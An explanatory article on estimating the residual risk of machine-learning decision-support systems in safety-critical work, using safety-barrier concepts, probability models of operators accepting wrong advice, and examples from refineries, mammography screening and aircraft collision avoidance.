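# Estimating the residual risk of machine-learning suggestions in safety-critical decision support

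## Machine suggestions, residual risk and safety barriers

In safety-critical decision support, a machine-learning system suggests what to do and a person decides whether to do it. Such systems are in use or on trial in control rooms, cockpits, drilling operations and clinics. The person catches some wrong suggestions and accepts others, and safeguards such as automatic trips and relief valves stop some of the accepted ones from doing harm. The residual risk is the risk that remains after the person's review and these safeguards. Engineers and researchers estimate it from probability models, tests, experiments, simulation, operating records and expert judgement. Companies and regulators then decide whether it is low enough.

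An operator might want help from machine suggestions during an alarm flood, when alarms arrive faster than anyone can read them. On 24 July 1994 an electrical storm upset several units at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, and about five hours later there was an explosion. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), reports that the outlet valve of a process vessel was shut while the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept sending liquid hydrocarbon into the vessel. Once the vessel was full, the liquid could leave only through the pressure relief system and the flare line, which could not cope with it. A pipe failed and about 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour escaped. The causes HSE lists include screens that gave no overview of the process and too many alarms for the operators to respond well.

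Nobody at Milford Haven had a machine-learning adviser, but researchers have since built one for a simulated formaldehyde plant. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, put 47 participants through plant upsets, some with the adviser and some without. It detects a deviation, tells the operator what has deviated and shows a procedure, which changes as the plant changes. One component learns control settings by trial and error. Another is an influence diagram, a network of causes, probabilities and costs that draws on expert knowledge. From the observations *e*, the diagram yields a probability for each possible cause *h*, and the system recommends the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

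EU(*a*) = Σ U(*a*, *h*) × P(*h* | *e*), summed over all causes *h*

### How a wrong suggestion becomes an accident

Suppose an adviser of this kind had been monitoring a vessel like the one at Milford Haven. (The numbers here are invented.) The level reading is high, either because the outlet valve has stuck shut or because the level gauge is faulty. Stopping the feed costs 10 units of lost production in both cases. Continuing costs nothing if the gauge is faulty and 1,000 units if the valve is stuck. Its expected cost is therefore 1,000 times the probability of a stuck valve, which is lower than the cost of stopping whenever that probability is below 1%. The valve's position signal reads "open", so the model puts the probability at 0.2%, and the screen advises the operator to continue the feed and have the gauge checked. The calculation is correct, but the position signal is false. With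 a true signal, the probability might have been 90%, and the same formula would have recommended stopping.

The operator has a few minutes and a screen full of alarms. She can reject the advice or look for a second reading, such as the flow downstream of the vessel. If she accepts the advice, the level keeps rising, and the wrong output has put the plant in a dangerous state. A trip with its own level sensor would then cut the feed, and the episode would end in an unplanned shutdown. But if she also believes the advice that the level readings are false and overrides the trip, one wrong diagnosis has caused both her judgement and the trip to fail, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The outcome then depends on the pipes, the ignition sources and who is nearby.

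This chain can unfold without any alarm about the adviser itself. In *“State of the art” for responsible use of artificial intelligence*, a report by the assurance company DNV for the Norwegian offshore safety regulator Havtil, Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues (2024) expect this lack of warning to be the main difficulty in many cases. A model will not necessarily raise an alarm in a rare situation missing from its training data. Someone or something has to notice the unsafe state by other means, early enough to act.

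### The basic terms

A *suggestion* is an output of a machine-learning system that a person may accept, change or reject before it takes effect. "Continue the feed" is a suggestion, but a trip signal that closes a valve automatically is not, because nobody can reject it. A *demand* is an occasion when a person, a machine or a barrier must perform correctly. Each time the outlet valve sticks, it places a demand on the operator, and it places one on the trip only if she responds incorrectly.

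A *safety barrier* is a technical, operational or organisational measure that prevents a hazardous event or limits its consequences. The trip is a technical barrier, and the operator stopping the feed is an operational one. An organisational barrier might be a qualified panel operator whose defined role is to watch that vessel during upsets.

The *probability of failure on demand* (PFD) is the chance that a barrier fails when needed. A trip that fails on one demand in a hundred has a PFD of 0.01. The *risk reduction factor* (RRF) is one divided by the PFD, so the same trip has an RRF of 100.

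The remaining two terms can be calculated from these. Suppose the valve sticks once every two years, the unaided operator misjudges the situation one time in ten, and the trip's PFD is 0.01. The vessel then overfills 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0005 times a year, or once in 2,000 years. This is the *baseline*, the risk of the same operation without the machine's suggestions. Risk also includes the severity of each event, but the harm per event is the same throughout this example. If the machine's suggestions cut the operator's errors to one in twenty, the frequency falls to once in 4,000 years. This is the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after all safeguards, including the person's own check, have been applied.

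The multiplication is valid only if the operator and the trip fail independently. If the operator also overrides the trip in one out of ten cases where the advice misleads her, the chance that the trip fails to act is about 0.11 instead of 0.01, and the vessel overfills roughly once in 370 years. The adviser has then halved the operator's errors but made overfilling more than five times as frequent as in the baseline. Real plants will have different numbers, perhaps much more favorable ones, but an estimate that considers only the operator's error rate can be wrong even about whether the risk rises or falls.

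Safety engineers usually set out such a chain as a *bow-tie*, a diagram with the hazardous event at the knot. Threats and preventive barriers are on the left; mitigating barriers and consequences are on the right. For the vessel, a very small bow-tie would look like this:

| Threat | Preventive barriers | Hazardous event | Mitigating barriers | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlet valve sticks shut | Operator stops the feed; high-level trip | Vessel overfills into the relief line | Flare system able to handle liquid; cooling water; exclusion zone | Fire, injuries, damage |

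Markussen and colleagues draw a different bow-tie diagram, whose central event is an operation made unsafe by data or a command from an AI-based system. The threats include poor data, a model that has degraded as conditions changed, software errors and sabotage. The preventive barriers include regular testing, comparison with tools that work in another way, and restricting the AI to advice so that people take part in critical decisions. The barriers on the right side, which act after the event, are manual override, independent control functions, shutdown systems and rules that keep people out of the danger zone. They add that an override is not an independent barrier if its software runs on the same hardware as the AI.

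The operator appears on both sides of that diagram, as the person who weighs the advice and the person who would override it. An analyst who gives full credit for both roles assumes that an operator who has just accepted a wrong diagnosis will recognise the error a few minutes later from the same screens.

### Five classes of safety-related system

Dedicated safety systems are not the only ones that can contribute to a major accident. Markussen and colleagues therefore use "safety-related system" as a collective name for five classes:

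| Class | Function | Example | Established standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Detects a hazardous condition and brings the process to a safe state | Emergency shutdown | Many and strict, among them IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 |
| Control and monitoring | Regulates the process | Process control, drilling control | Several, among them ISO 10418 |
| Advisory | Analyses data and suggests actions | Diagnosis during an alarm flood | Few |
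| Planning | Coordinates operations and maintenance that could cause an accident | Plan for a heavy lift | Few |
| Condition monitoring | Tracks equipment and predicts failures | Vibration trend on a pump | Some, among them ISO 13374 |

They expect AI to reach advisory applications early and think it unlikely to enter safety systems in the short term. Havtil uses a coarser division. In its *AI requires a holistic perspective*, Torleif Husebø, Havtil's head of process integrity, separates systems with an indirect effect on safety, often decision support, from those directly connected to it, such as emergency shutdown. Most AI now in use has an indirect effect. Husebø also says that only a small step separates software that optimises drilling from software with a safety-critical effect.

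An indirect effect on safety can still be harmful. Advice on a lift or a drilling operation can be wrong in ways the operator finds hard to see, and then nobody activates the emergency function. A maintenance adviser can recommend fewer overhauls than the equipment needs. Markussen and colleagues also describe a slower route to harm, in which a company uses an advisory system's output to justify testing its equipment less often. If hidden faults arise in a trip at a rate λ and technicians test it at intervals of τ, its average PFD is roughly λτ/2. At 0.02 faults a year and one test a year, the PFD is 0.01 and the RRF is 100. Testing every two years instead doubles the PFD to 0.02 and halves the RRF to 50, even though no operator has accepted a bad instruction in an emergency.

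Few standards cover advisory systems, which Markussen and colleagues attribute to how the petroleum industry handles software in general. The industry assumes that control functions will fail from time to time and puts independent barriers behind them, so strict requirements apply to the barriers and not to the control functions. A safety function must reach a safety integrity level, a grade of reliability under IEC 61508 and related standards. Engineers do not calculate how likely its software is to fail. They follow development rules so demanding that the standards treat dangerous software faults as negligible compared with random hardware faults, a simplification that the DNV authors admit is open to criticism. Engineers neither apply these rules to advisory systems nor calculate how likely those systems are to fail.

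This division of labour is reasonable as long as the barrier can detect trouble by itself. A pressure trip with its own sensor works whether the pressure rose because of a bad valve or bad advice. The division is less reasonable where a person has to notice the problem and press the button, and the standards recommend an RRF of no more than 10 for a barrier that needs human activation. More automation tends to create more functions of this kind. Markussen and colleagues observe that systems once considered merely advisory have already become more critical as companies base more decisions on software.

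Norwegian regulations require barriers that can identify dangerous conditions, make accidents less likely and limit harm, with sufficient independence between barriers where more than one is necessary. In *Follow-up of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), a letter to the industry, the regulator Havtil confirms that these requirements also apply when AI is part of a barrier function, and warns that decision support can affect safety directly as well as indirectly. But these requirements only specify the results that barriers must achieve, and Havtil acknowledges in *Artificial intelligence is also a risk factor* that the rules may lack references to good norms and industry standards for AI. Havtil has already found "examples of weak risk management", as it reports in *Weak risk management of AI in high hazard industry*.

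The European Union's AI Act is also unclear about advisory systems, according to Markussen and colleagues. The Act treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in critical infrastructure, including gas supply, and it defines safety components to include anything whose failure endangers people or property. But it exempts systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only improve work a person has already finished or do preparatory work for an assessment. An alarm-flood adviser could plausibly be classed as high-risk or exempt. The law firm Baker Botts reported in 2026 that a political agreement on the Act would move its deadlines but not change the duties or the classification analysis.

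### Three roles in barrier management

An adviser that is neither a safety system nor harmless has no obvious place in a bow-tie. Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), who work on safety technology at the Norwegian energy company Equinor, offer an answer in *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*. They describe three roles that AI can have in barrier management.

The AI can itself be a technical barrier element that intervenes in an accident scenario without human approval, for example by shutting down equipment. An analyst can then place it in the bow-tie and assign it its own PFD, but it must meet the same requirements as any other barrier, and compliance is currently very hard to demonstrate.

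In another, the AI is a performance-shaping factor for technical barrier elements. A *performance-shaping factor* is a condition that makes a barrier or a human task more or less reliable without being a barrier itself, such as maintenance for a valve or fatigue for an operator. Ringstad and colleagues have in mind an application that gathers data from across a facility, monitors the integrity of its technical barriers and looks for unusual combinations of factors that may be the start of an accident. If the application overlooks a failing sensor, the trip that relies on that sensor has a higher PFD.

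The AI can also be a performance-shaping factor for safety-critical human tasks, which the Equinor authors call operational barrier elements. Their example is an application that diagnoses the status of a facility during an alarm flood. The adviser in the vessel example therefore changes the number in the operator's box in the bow-tie and has no box of its own. Estimating its effect requires comparing the operator's performance with and without it, and a test of the model's accuracy supplies only part of that comparison. Ringstad and colleagues make a related complaint that some current risk assessments only test predictive ability in laboratory-like conditions, cut off from the operation where people will use the system.

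Equinor's account and DNV's bow-tie give the operator different roles. In Equinor's account, she guards against hazards from the plant, and the AI helps or hinders her, whereas in DNV's diagram she guards against errors by the AI. Both descriptions are true of the same operator, but she makes only one decision, and an analysis that draws on both diagrams can easily count it twice.

Ringstad and colleagues also point to a weakness that is directly relevant to alarm floods. Plants produce a lot of data about normal operation and very little about incidents, so a model may perform worst when operators most want help. Ringstad and colleagues do not offer a method for quantifying these problems, and they say that practical tools still need work.

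### Two opposed intuitions

People tend to start from one of two intuitions about machine advice. The more comfortable one is that advice is low-risk because a person decides whether to act on it. On this view, the person has other instruments, knows the plant and can refuse, so an accident requires a human error as well as a machine error. Reasoning like this underlies the restriction to advice in DNV's list of preventive barriers and the exemptions in the AI Act. Bergh (2025), a senior adviser at Havtil, similarly concluded a presentation to the offshore industry by saying that AI should support decision-making and not replace it.

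Some experimental evidence supports the benefits. Abbas and colleagues cite a study in which 32 graduate students made 25% fewer errors when they used a system that identifies the right procedure for abnormal events in a nuclear plant. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) reports better performance and lower workload with AI support on the formaldehyde simulator. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes a larger study on a simulated formaldehyde plant, in which four groups of 23 people had different levels of support, one of which included an AI system. Most of these participants were students, with a mean age of 25, and experienced crews may well behave differently. Comparing averages also mixes right and wrong suggestions together, so it can show that an adviser helps overall while revealing little about what people do when the adviser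 is wrong.

The opposite view is that people cannot reliably catch a machine's errors. Markussen and colleagues support it with a review of decades of research on automation. People who only supervise lose track of the situation, come to assume that all is well, and lean towards the machine's answer. Fluent text from a language model may make a poor plan more convincing, and small deviations are hard even for an expert to see. An operator who has seen a system be right for months is also less ready to take over when it is wrong. The DNV authors conclude that operators may be unable to act adequately as an independent safety barrier, and Ringstad and colleagues likewise criticise the habit of treating the human as the ultimate barrier. Mietkiewicz and colleagues, whose simulator results were favourable, also caution that situation awareness may fall as operators come to depend on the support.

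In Havtil's *AI and risk in Norway's petroleum industry*, Bergh says that people "still have a hand on the wheel", but that their attention may wander or what the machine presents as true may cloud their judgement.

The two intuitions differ over a quantity that could in principle be measured, the *acceptance of wrong advice*, which is the probability that the person decides wrongly, given that the machine has failed. Suppose the adviser fails on one demand in twenty. If operators go along with one in ten of those failures, the wrong advice leads to 5 wrong decisions per 1,000 demands; if they go along with eight in ten, it leads to 40. There is no reason to expect the same value in every workplace. The first intuition may hold for an operator with half an hour and a separate flow meter, and the second for the same operator with two minutes and only the faulty valve signal.

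## Probability models of a person deciding with machine advice

Those totals of 5 and 40 wrong decisions per 1,000 demands count only the demands on which the adviser failed. Operators also make wrong decisions after good advice, because they reject it, misread it or act on it too late. If the adviser is right on 950 of the 1,000 demands and the operator still errs on 2% of those, that adds 19 wrong decisions, nearly four times the lower total. A useful model has to include these errors and allow for the possibility that having an adviser changes how people work.

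Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, built a probability model of breast cancer screening. A specialist, called the reader, examines mammograms (X-ray images of the breasts) and decides whether to recall the patient for further tests. A computer aid marks areas for the reader to check. Its designers meant these marks, called prompts, to make up for lapses of attention, not to serve as a diagnosis.

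The model covers only patients who have cancer. The machine (M) fails when it does not prompt the features that indicate the cancer, and the human reader (H) fails when they do not recall the patient for further tests. The reader's decision is the system's output, so the system fails whenever the reader does. Equations of the same form describe false alarms, but the paper leaves the trade-off between missed cancers and false alarms to later work.

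### Why multiplying the error rates goes wrong

Engineers might first treat the reader and the aid as two detectors in parallel. A suspicious feature escapes only if both overlook it, and the reader then classifies whatever either of them has noticed. Write *f* for failure, Ho for the event that the reader overlooks the feature and Hc for the event that the reader misclassifies it. If all these errors are independent, then

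P(system failure) = P(Mf) × P(Ho) + P(Hc) × [1 − P(Mf) × P(Ho)]

As an invented example, suppose the aid misses 10% of cancers, and the reader overlooks 20% and misclassifies 10% of the rest. The reader alone would fail on 28% of cancers, and the formula gives 11.8% with the aid. The approach is convenient because a hospital could take the reader's error rates from records of unaided work and the machine's from a test on stored images, without studying the two together.

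But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because some cancers are hard to see for people and algorithms alike. This is so even if the reader and the aid never influence each other on any single image. Across many images, their misses still tend to coincide:

P(both miss) = P(Mf) × P(Ho) + covariance

The covariance is positive if the images hard for the reader are also hard for the aid. It is negative if the aid does well on the images hard for the reader and the reader does well on those hard for the aid, in which case the aid is more useful than one would expect from its accuracy alone.

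*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) still multiplies error rates without this correction. It pairs a person who is right 80% of the time with an AI that is right 60% of the time and calculates a joint failure rate of 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%, though it makes the gain conditional on weakly correlated errors and on people acting on the AI's prompts. Correlation matters a good deal. Suppose half the hazards are hard, and the person misses 35% of the hard ones and 5% of the others, while the AI misses 70% and 10%. The average error rates are still 20% and 40%, but if errors are independent within each group, they both miss the same 12.5% of hazards, and the gain over the person alone shrinks from 12 percentage points to 7.5.

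With enough data, an analyst could estimate the covariance and keep the parallel model. Strigini and colleagues have other doubts about the model that are harder to resolve. Readers may not detect and classify in two separate steps, and nobody can observe what passes between the steps. Readers may judge a feature differently if the machine detected it first. Their error rates without the aid may not hold when they use it.

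Hospitals can ask readers to examine the films before looking at the prompts, but nothing forces readers to work that way. Even if they did, the prompts might still influence their first reading. *Automation bias* (Gadala, 2017) reports an experiment with a glaucoma risk calculator in which the presence of a tool's advice affected people's decisions even before they saw the advice.

### The conditional model

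Strigini and colleagues therefore give up the attempt to separate the reader's work from the machine's. On every case the machine either succeeds (Ms) or fails (Mf), so the reader's failures fall into two groups:

P(Hf) = P(Hf and Ms) + P(Hf and Mf)

Writing each joint probability as a conditional probability times the probability of its condition gives the model:

P(Hf) = P(Hf|Ms) × P(Ms) + P(Hf|Mf) × P(Mf)

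P(Hf|Mf) is the probability that the person accepts wrong advice, which for the mammography aid means a missing prompt. P(Hf|Ms) is the probability that the person decides wrongly after correct advice. In the control-room example with the more optimistic estimates, the total probability of a wrong decision is 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.024, or 24 wrong decisions per 1,000 demands.

The equation is an identity, so it holds whether people obey the machine, ignore it or do something in between. The two conditional probabilities reflect that behaviour, so both must be estimated from people working with the machine. Testing the machine alone gives only P(Mf).

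Cases also differ in difficulty. The model handles this by sorting them into classes *x* and weighting each class by its share *p*(*x*) of real use, the demand profile:

P(Hf) = Σ *p*(*x*) × [P(Hf|Ms, *x*) × P(Ms|*x*) + P(Hf|Mf, *x*) × P(Mf|*x*)]

Cases have to be grouped into classes because nobody could estimate three parameters for each patient. The cases in a class should be about equally hard for the reader and about equally hard for the machine. If they are, an analyst can measure the parameters in a trial and predict results in a clinic by changing only the weights. This is useful because researchers include a higher proportion of cancers in trials than clinics see. Fewer than 1% of screened women have cancer, and a trial with so few cancers would take far too long. Strigini and colleagues warn that readers may behave differently when cancers are common, and that it will often be hard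 to establish whether the classes are good enough.

### The worked example

The paper illustrates the calculation with two classes. The values describe no actual product, but the authors consider their size realistic.

| | Easy cases | Difficult cases |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases in the trial | 80% | 20% |
| Share of cases in the field | 90% | 10% |
| Machine failure | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Reader fails after machine success | 0.14 | 0.40 |
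| Reader fails after machine failure | 0.18 | 0.90 |

The failure probabilities for the two classes are

Easy: 0.14 × 0.93 + 0.18 × 0.07 = 0.143

Difficult: 0.40 × 0.59 + 0.90 × 0.41 = 0.605

and weighting them by the two demand profiles gives

Trial: 0.8 × 0.143 + 0.2 × 0.605 = 0.235

Field: 0.9 × 0.143 + 0.1 × 0.605 = 0.189

The trial's failure rate is about a quarter higher than the field's, although the readers behave the same way in both. An analyst who ignored the classes of cases would overestimate the field's rate. Pooled over all the trial's cases, the probability of accepting wrong advice is 0.61 and the error rate after correct advice is 0.18. Combining these figures with the machine's average failure rate in the field, 0.104, gives a predicted field failure rate of 0.221 instead of the correct 0.189. The pooled probability of accepting wrong advice is 0.46 in the field. This probability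 depends on the mix of cases as well as on the readers, so quoting it without the demand profile is risky.

If the designers can make machine failures ten times rarer in one of the two classes, easy cases seem the natural ones to improve because they are nine times as common in the field.

| Version of the aid | System failure, trial | System failure, field |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.235 | 0.189 |
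| Ten times fewer failures on easy cases | 0.233 | 0.187 |
| Ten times fewer failures on difficult cases | 0.198 | 0.171 |
| No machine failures at all | 0.192 | 0.166 |

The improvement on easy cases achieves almost nothing. (The bottom row is not in the paper but follows from the same formula.)

### How much the machine's failures matter

The explanation lies in the difference between the reader's two error rates, which Strigini and colleagues call *t*(*x*):

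*t*(*x*) = P(Hf|Mf, *x*) − P(Hf|Ms, *x*)

Substituting it into the model gives

P(Hf) = Σ *p*(*x*) × [P(Hf|Ms, *x*) + P(Mf|*x*) × *t*(*x*)]

If *t*(*x*) is 1, the reader is right exactly when the machine is right. If it is 0, the reader fails equally often whether the machine is right or wrong. In this example, *t*(*x*) is 0.04 for easy cases and 0.50 for difficult ones. Cutting machine failures on easy cases from 7% to 0.7% lowers system failure in the field by 0.9 × 0.063 × 0.04 = 0.0023. The same tenfold cut on difficult cases lowers it by 0.1 × 0.369 × 0.50 = 0.0185, about eight times as much.

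The probability of failure also has a lower limit, P(Hf|Ms), because the term with *t*(*x*) disappears as machine failures approach zero. In the example this limit is 0.9 × 0.14 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.166, so 88% of the missed cancers would still be missed with a perfect machine. A better algorithm cannot remove these failures as long as readers respond to correct prompts as they do now, though more skilled readers might.

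Averages conceal part of the risk as well. The same sum can take the form

P(Hf) = average P(Hf|Ms) + average P(Mf) × average *t* + covariance of P(Mf) and *t*

This covariance measures whether the machine fails most on the kinds of case where its failures affect the reader most. For the field, the three terms are 0.166, 0.104 × 0.086 = 0.009 and 0.014. Someone who knew only the averages would predict 0.175, which leaves out the covariance of 0.014. A designer who improves average accuracy by working on the cases that are easiest to improve may do little for patients.

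A high *t* does not prove that the machine influences the reader, however. Suppose a reader ignores the aid completely and misses 15% of the easy cancers and 60% of the difficult ones. Within each class, *t* is zero. But if an analyst pools the field cases, this reader misses 33% of the cancers that the aid missed and only 18% of those that it prompted, because difficult cases are overrepresented among the aid's failures. The apparent *t* is 0.15. Any class that mixes easier and harder cases can have a misleadingly high *t* for the same reason, so Strigini and colleagues suggest regarding *t* as a "coherence index", a measure of how strongly the reader's results are associated with the machine's.

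### The unaided baseline needs its own measurement

Both error rates in the model describe people using the machine, so P(Hf|Mf) is not the error rate of a person working alone. The two are easy to confuse because a machine that misses a cancer seems to leave the reader where she would have been without it. If they were the same, *t* would be the benefit of perfect advice and no separate baseline would be necessary.

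*Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) explains why this is a mistake. A reader who has learned that the tool rarely misses anything may search unprompted areas less thoroughly. Another may begin to demand stronger evidence before recalling a patient without a prompt. This can be rational, because prompts lead to extra recalls and a clinic can handle only a limited number. False prompts also take time and attention, which can make readers' decisions worse even on cases where the tool is right. These harmful effects don't require a lazy or trusting reader, and in the group's mammography study they could occur even when readers openly mistrusted the tool.

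The choice of assumption can decide whether a model predicts benefit or harm. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) models an engineer who checks an AI's list of hazards. Working alone, the engineer would find 85% of the hazards and the AI 65%. If the engineer also found 85% of the hazards missing from the AI's list, the two together would find 95%. Siddique assumes instead that the list narrows the engineer's thinking, diverts effort into checking its entries, makes the engineer doubt findings the AI did not make, and leads managers to allow less time. With the values chosen for these effects, the engineer finds fewer than 9% of the missing hazards, and the pair finds 68%, less than the engineer alone. By Siddique's formula, the AI would have to find about 84% by itself for the pair to match the engineer working alone. (The paper prints 74%, which does not follow from the formula.)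 In the notation used above, the two assumptions differ only in P(Hf|Mf), which is 0.15 under the first and 0.91 under the second. Siddique's values are illustrative rather than measured, so the model shows how such harm could arise but not how common it is.

Some data suggest a milder effect. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports people's accuracy with and without help on 122 items for which the AI had low confidence. With one form of help, accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points over the unaided baseline on the 46 items that the AI answered correctly. On the 76 items that the AI got wrong, it rose by 5.3 points, which could easily be chance. Wrong advice therefore did not detectably raise the error rate above the unaided rate in this study. Making that comparison required an unaided group, and the result is weak evidence about radiologists or panel operators.

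Write *u* for the unaided error rate in a class of cases. The advice reduces errors in that class only if P(Hf|Ms) + P(Mf) × *t* is smaller than *u*, or, when *t* is positive, if

P(Mf) < [*u* − P(Hf|Ms)] / *t*

*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* quotes a rule of thumb from earlier research that automation that is right less than about 70–75% of the time may be worse than none. The inequality suggests that no single threshold fits every task. The mammography example contains no unaided rates, but if we assume that readers alone miss 17% of easy cancers and 55% of difficult ones, the break-even machine failure rate is 75% for easy cases and 30% for difficult ones. The aid fails on 7% of easy cases and 41% of difficult ones, so it would help with the easy cases and do harm with the difficult ones.

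Under these assumptions, the failure rate in the field would be 0.208 without the aid (0.9 × 0.17 + 0.1 × 0.55) and 0.189 with it. Per 1,000 cancers, readers using the aid would miss about 24 fewer easy ones but between 5 and 6 more difficult ones. Alberdi and colleagues describe this possibility as a transfer of risk from some patients to others, perhaps from one age or ethnic group to another. If missing a difficult cancer did more than about four and a half times as much harm as missing an easy one, the aid would increase total harm even though it reduced the number of errors.

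A baseline can be biased. In *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model*, Underhill, Maki and colleagues (2023) simulated pilots who avoid each other by sight, to set a standard for collision avoidance equipment on drones. They assume that their simulated pilots see and react better than real ones, so a requirement based on them errs on the safe side. An analyst who underrated unaided people would overestimate the machine's benefit.

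### Unresolved and induced risk

Even a well-measured baseline gives only the net change. This change combines four possible outcomes for each case, which depend on what the person would have decided alone and what she decides with the advice.

| | Right with the advice | Wrong with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone | No error either way | Induced error |
| Wrong alone | Resolved error | Unresolved error |

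*Unresolved risk* is harm that would have happened without the system and that its advice fails to prevent. *Induced risk* is harm that would not have happened without the system's advice. The baseline risk is the sum of resolved and unresolved risk, and the residual risk, before any later barriers act, is the sum of unresolved and induced risk. Induced risk differs from the risk of accepting wrong advice. A person who accepts a wrong suggestion might have made the same mistake alone, in which case the error is unresolved. An error can also be induced when a person overlooks a correct prompt among a dozen false ones, if they would have avoided the error alone.

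The division is familiar in aviation. *TCAS Multiple Threat Encounter Analysis* (Billingsley, Espindle and Griffith, 2009) simulated the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which instructs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. TCAS follows fixed rules and does not use machine learning, but the same way of counting applies directly to systems that do. The study ran 253,720 encounters with one intruding aircraft and with two, and counted near-collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

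| Near-collisions | Resolved | Unresolved | Induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| One intruder | 39,711 | 316 | 203 |
| Two intruders | 39,327 | 700 | 1,055 |

With one intruder, TCAS reduced 40,027 near-collisions to 519. With two intruders, 1,755 remained, and the induced share rose from 39% to 60%, partly because a manoeuvre that avoids one aircraft can bring the plane close to the other. The number of resolved near-collisions barely changed, so counting only successes would not have revealed either increase. The simulated pilots followed the instructions after a standard delay of about five seconds, so none of the errors came from a pilot who refused or hesitated.

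Such a table is possible because a simulation can run the same encounter with and without TCAS. Drumm (1996) called the encounter as it would have unfolded without TCAS the "planned encounter". A radiologist, by contrast, can read a film for the first time only once, either with prompts or without them.

For this reason, induced risk is harder to estimate than the other quantities. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) study counterfactual harm, their term for cases where a person would have been right alone but is wrong with the system. They point out that observational data cannot determine how often this happens without added assumptions. A randomised comparison of aided and unaided readers gives only wide limits. If a fraction *u* fails alone and a fraction *r* fails with the aid, the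 induced fraction must lie between *r* − *u* (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of *r* and 1 − *u*. In the mammography example with the invented baseline, applying these limits to each class puts induced failures in the field between 0.5% and 17% of all cancers. Without the split into classes, the lower limit would be zero.

Straitouri and colleagues obtain narrower results for a design in which the system offers a short list of answers and the person must choose from it. They assume that a shorter list never turns a correct choice into a wrong one, provided it still contains the right answer. Harm then occurs exactly when the person would have been right alone and the list leaves out the right answer. Developers can count such cases before anyone uses the system, using only records of unaided decisions. But nobody can verify the assumption, because it concerns what the same person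 would have done on the same occasion with a different list.

A weaker assumption, that people do at least as well *on average* with the shorter list, can be tested by experiment but gives only a range for induced error. For example, if in 4% of cases people are right alone but the list omits the answer, and in 15% they are wrong alone but the list contains it, induced error lies between 4% and 19%. Data from two studies with human participants also showed a trade-off between accuracy and counterfactual harm, so the most accurate setting is not necessarily the least harmful. The method does not apply as it stands to most advisers, because they leave people free to reject everything on the screen.

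### A Bayesian framework from 2026

A more recent proposal starts from losses. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write the expected loss per decision as

E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H|F, A) × E[S|H]

The letters have different meanings here. F is a failure of the AI system, H is harm (no longer the human), S is the severity of the loss, and A is the level of automation on a scale from 0 to 1. P(H|F, A) is the chance that a failure causes harm at that level of automation. The paper argues that organisations spend too much on lowering P(F) and too little on lowering P(H|F, A).

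The derivation assumes that harm occurs only if the AI has failed, and that the level of automation does not affect how often it fails. If we also assume that a failed output always causes harm when carried out, P(H|F, A) equals the probability that the failed output is carried out. When a person must approve the AI's suggestions, this is the probability that the person accepts a suggestion when it is wrong.

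Assuming that harm requires an AI failure amounts to deleting P(Hf|Ms) × P(Ms) from the 2003 model. This may be a fair approximation for a trading program that acts by itself, but for decision support it can leave most of the risk out of the estimate. In the mammography example, the deleted term is 0.141 of the total 0.189, so the new formula would give 0.048. The assumption that a failed output always does harm once carried out overstates the risk, because it ignores any trip or relief valve that could prevent harm after the operator acts. The framework does include severity, which a complete estimate needs and the 2003 model lacks.

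Srivastava and Sah illustrate the formula with a lender that handles 1,000 credit applications a month. The AI fails on 3% of them, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. If 85% of the failures go through, the expected loss is $1,275,000 a month. If human reviewers catch 85% of the failures, the expected loss is $225,000. The benefit of human review depends on the 85% catch rate, which is an assumption.

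Their other illustration is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software deployment. They set the loss equal to P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million and conclude that P(F) was about 0.98. This treats one actual loss as if it were an average over many deployments, but a single disaster chosen because it happened is no basis for estimating how likely it was. They also use the automation score, 0.9, as though it were a probability of harm.

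P(F) looks feasible to measure, and the paper proposes using tests with known error rates or logs of failures that people caught in time. P(H|F, A) is harder to measure. For this, the paper suggests a database of more than 500 incidents from several industries, including at least 75 at low automation. Experts would code the automation level, and the database would include a count of all the deployments from which the incidents came. The paper leaves this work to the future and does not yet establish the shape of the relationship between A and harm.

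The automation score does not measure how often operators accept an adviser's wrong suggestions. It is the highest of three ratings, for decision authority, difficulty of override and slowness in detecting failures. A system whose proposals need human approval scores 0.5 on authority, so two advisers can both score 0.5 overall even if operators accept one in ten wrong suggestions from one and eight in ten from the other. The method is intended to infer harm from features such as override capability and the speed of a kill switch. Those features determine whether an operator can stop a bad action, but finding out how often operators do so would still require a trial. The Bayesian part, in which an organisation updates its estimate as incidents accumulate, does not solve this unless someone also records the occasions when nothing went wrong.

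### When people change with the machine

The calculation for the improved mammography aid lowered P(Mf) but held the reader's behaviour fixed. A reader who notices that the aid has improved may search less carefully. P(Hf|Mf) would then rise as P(Mf) falls, and the predicted gain may not occur.

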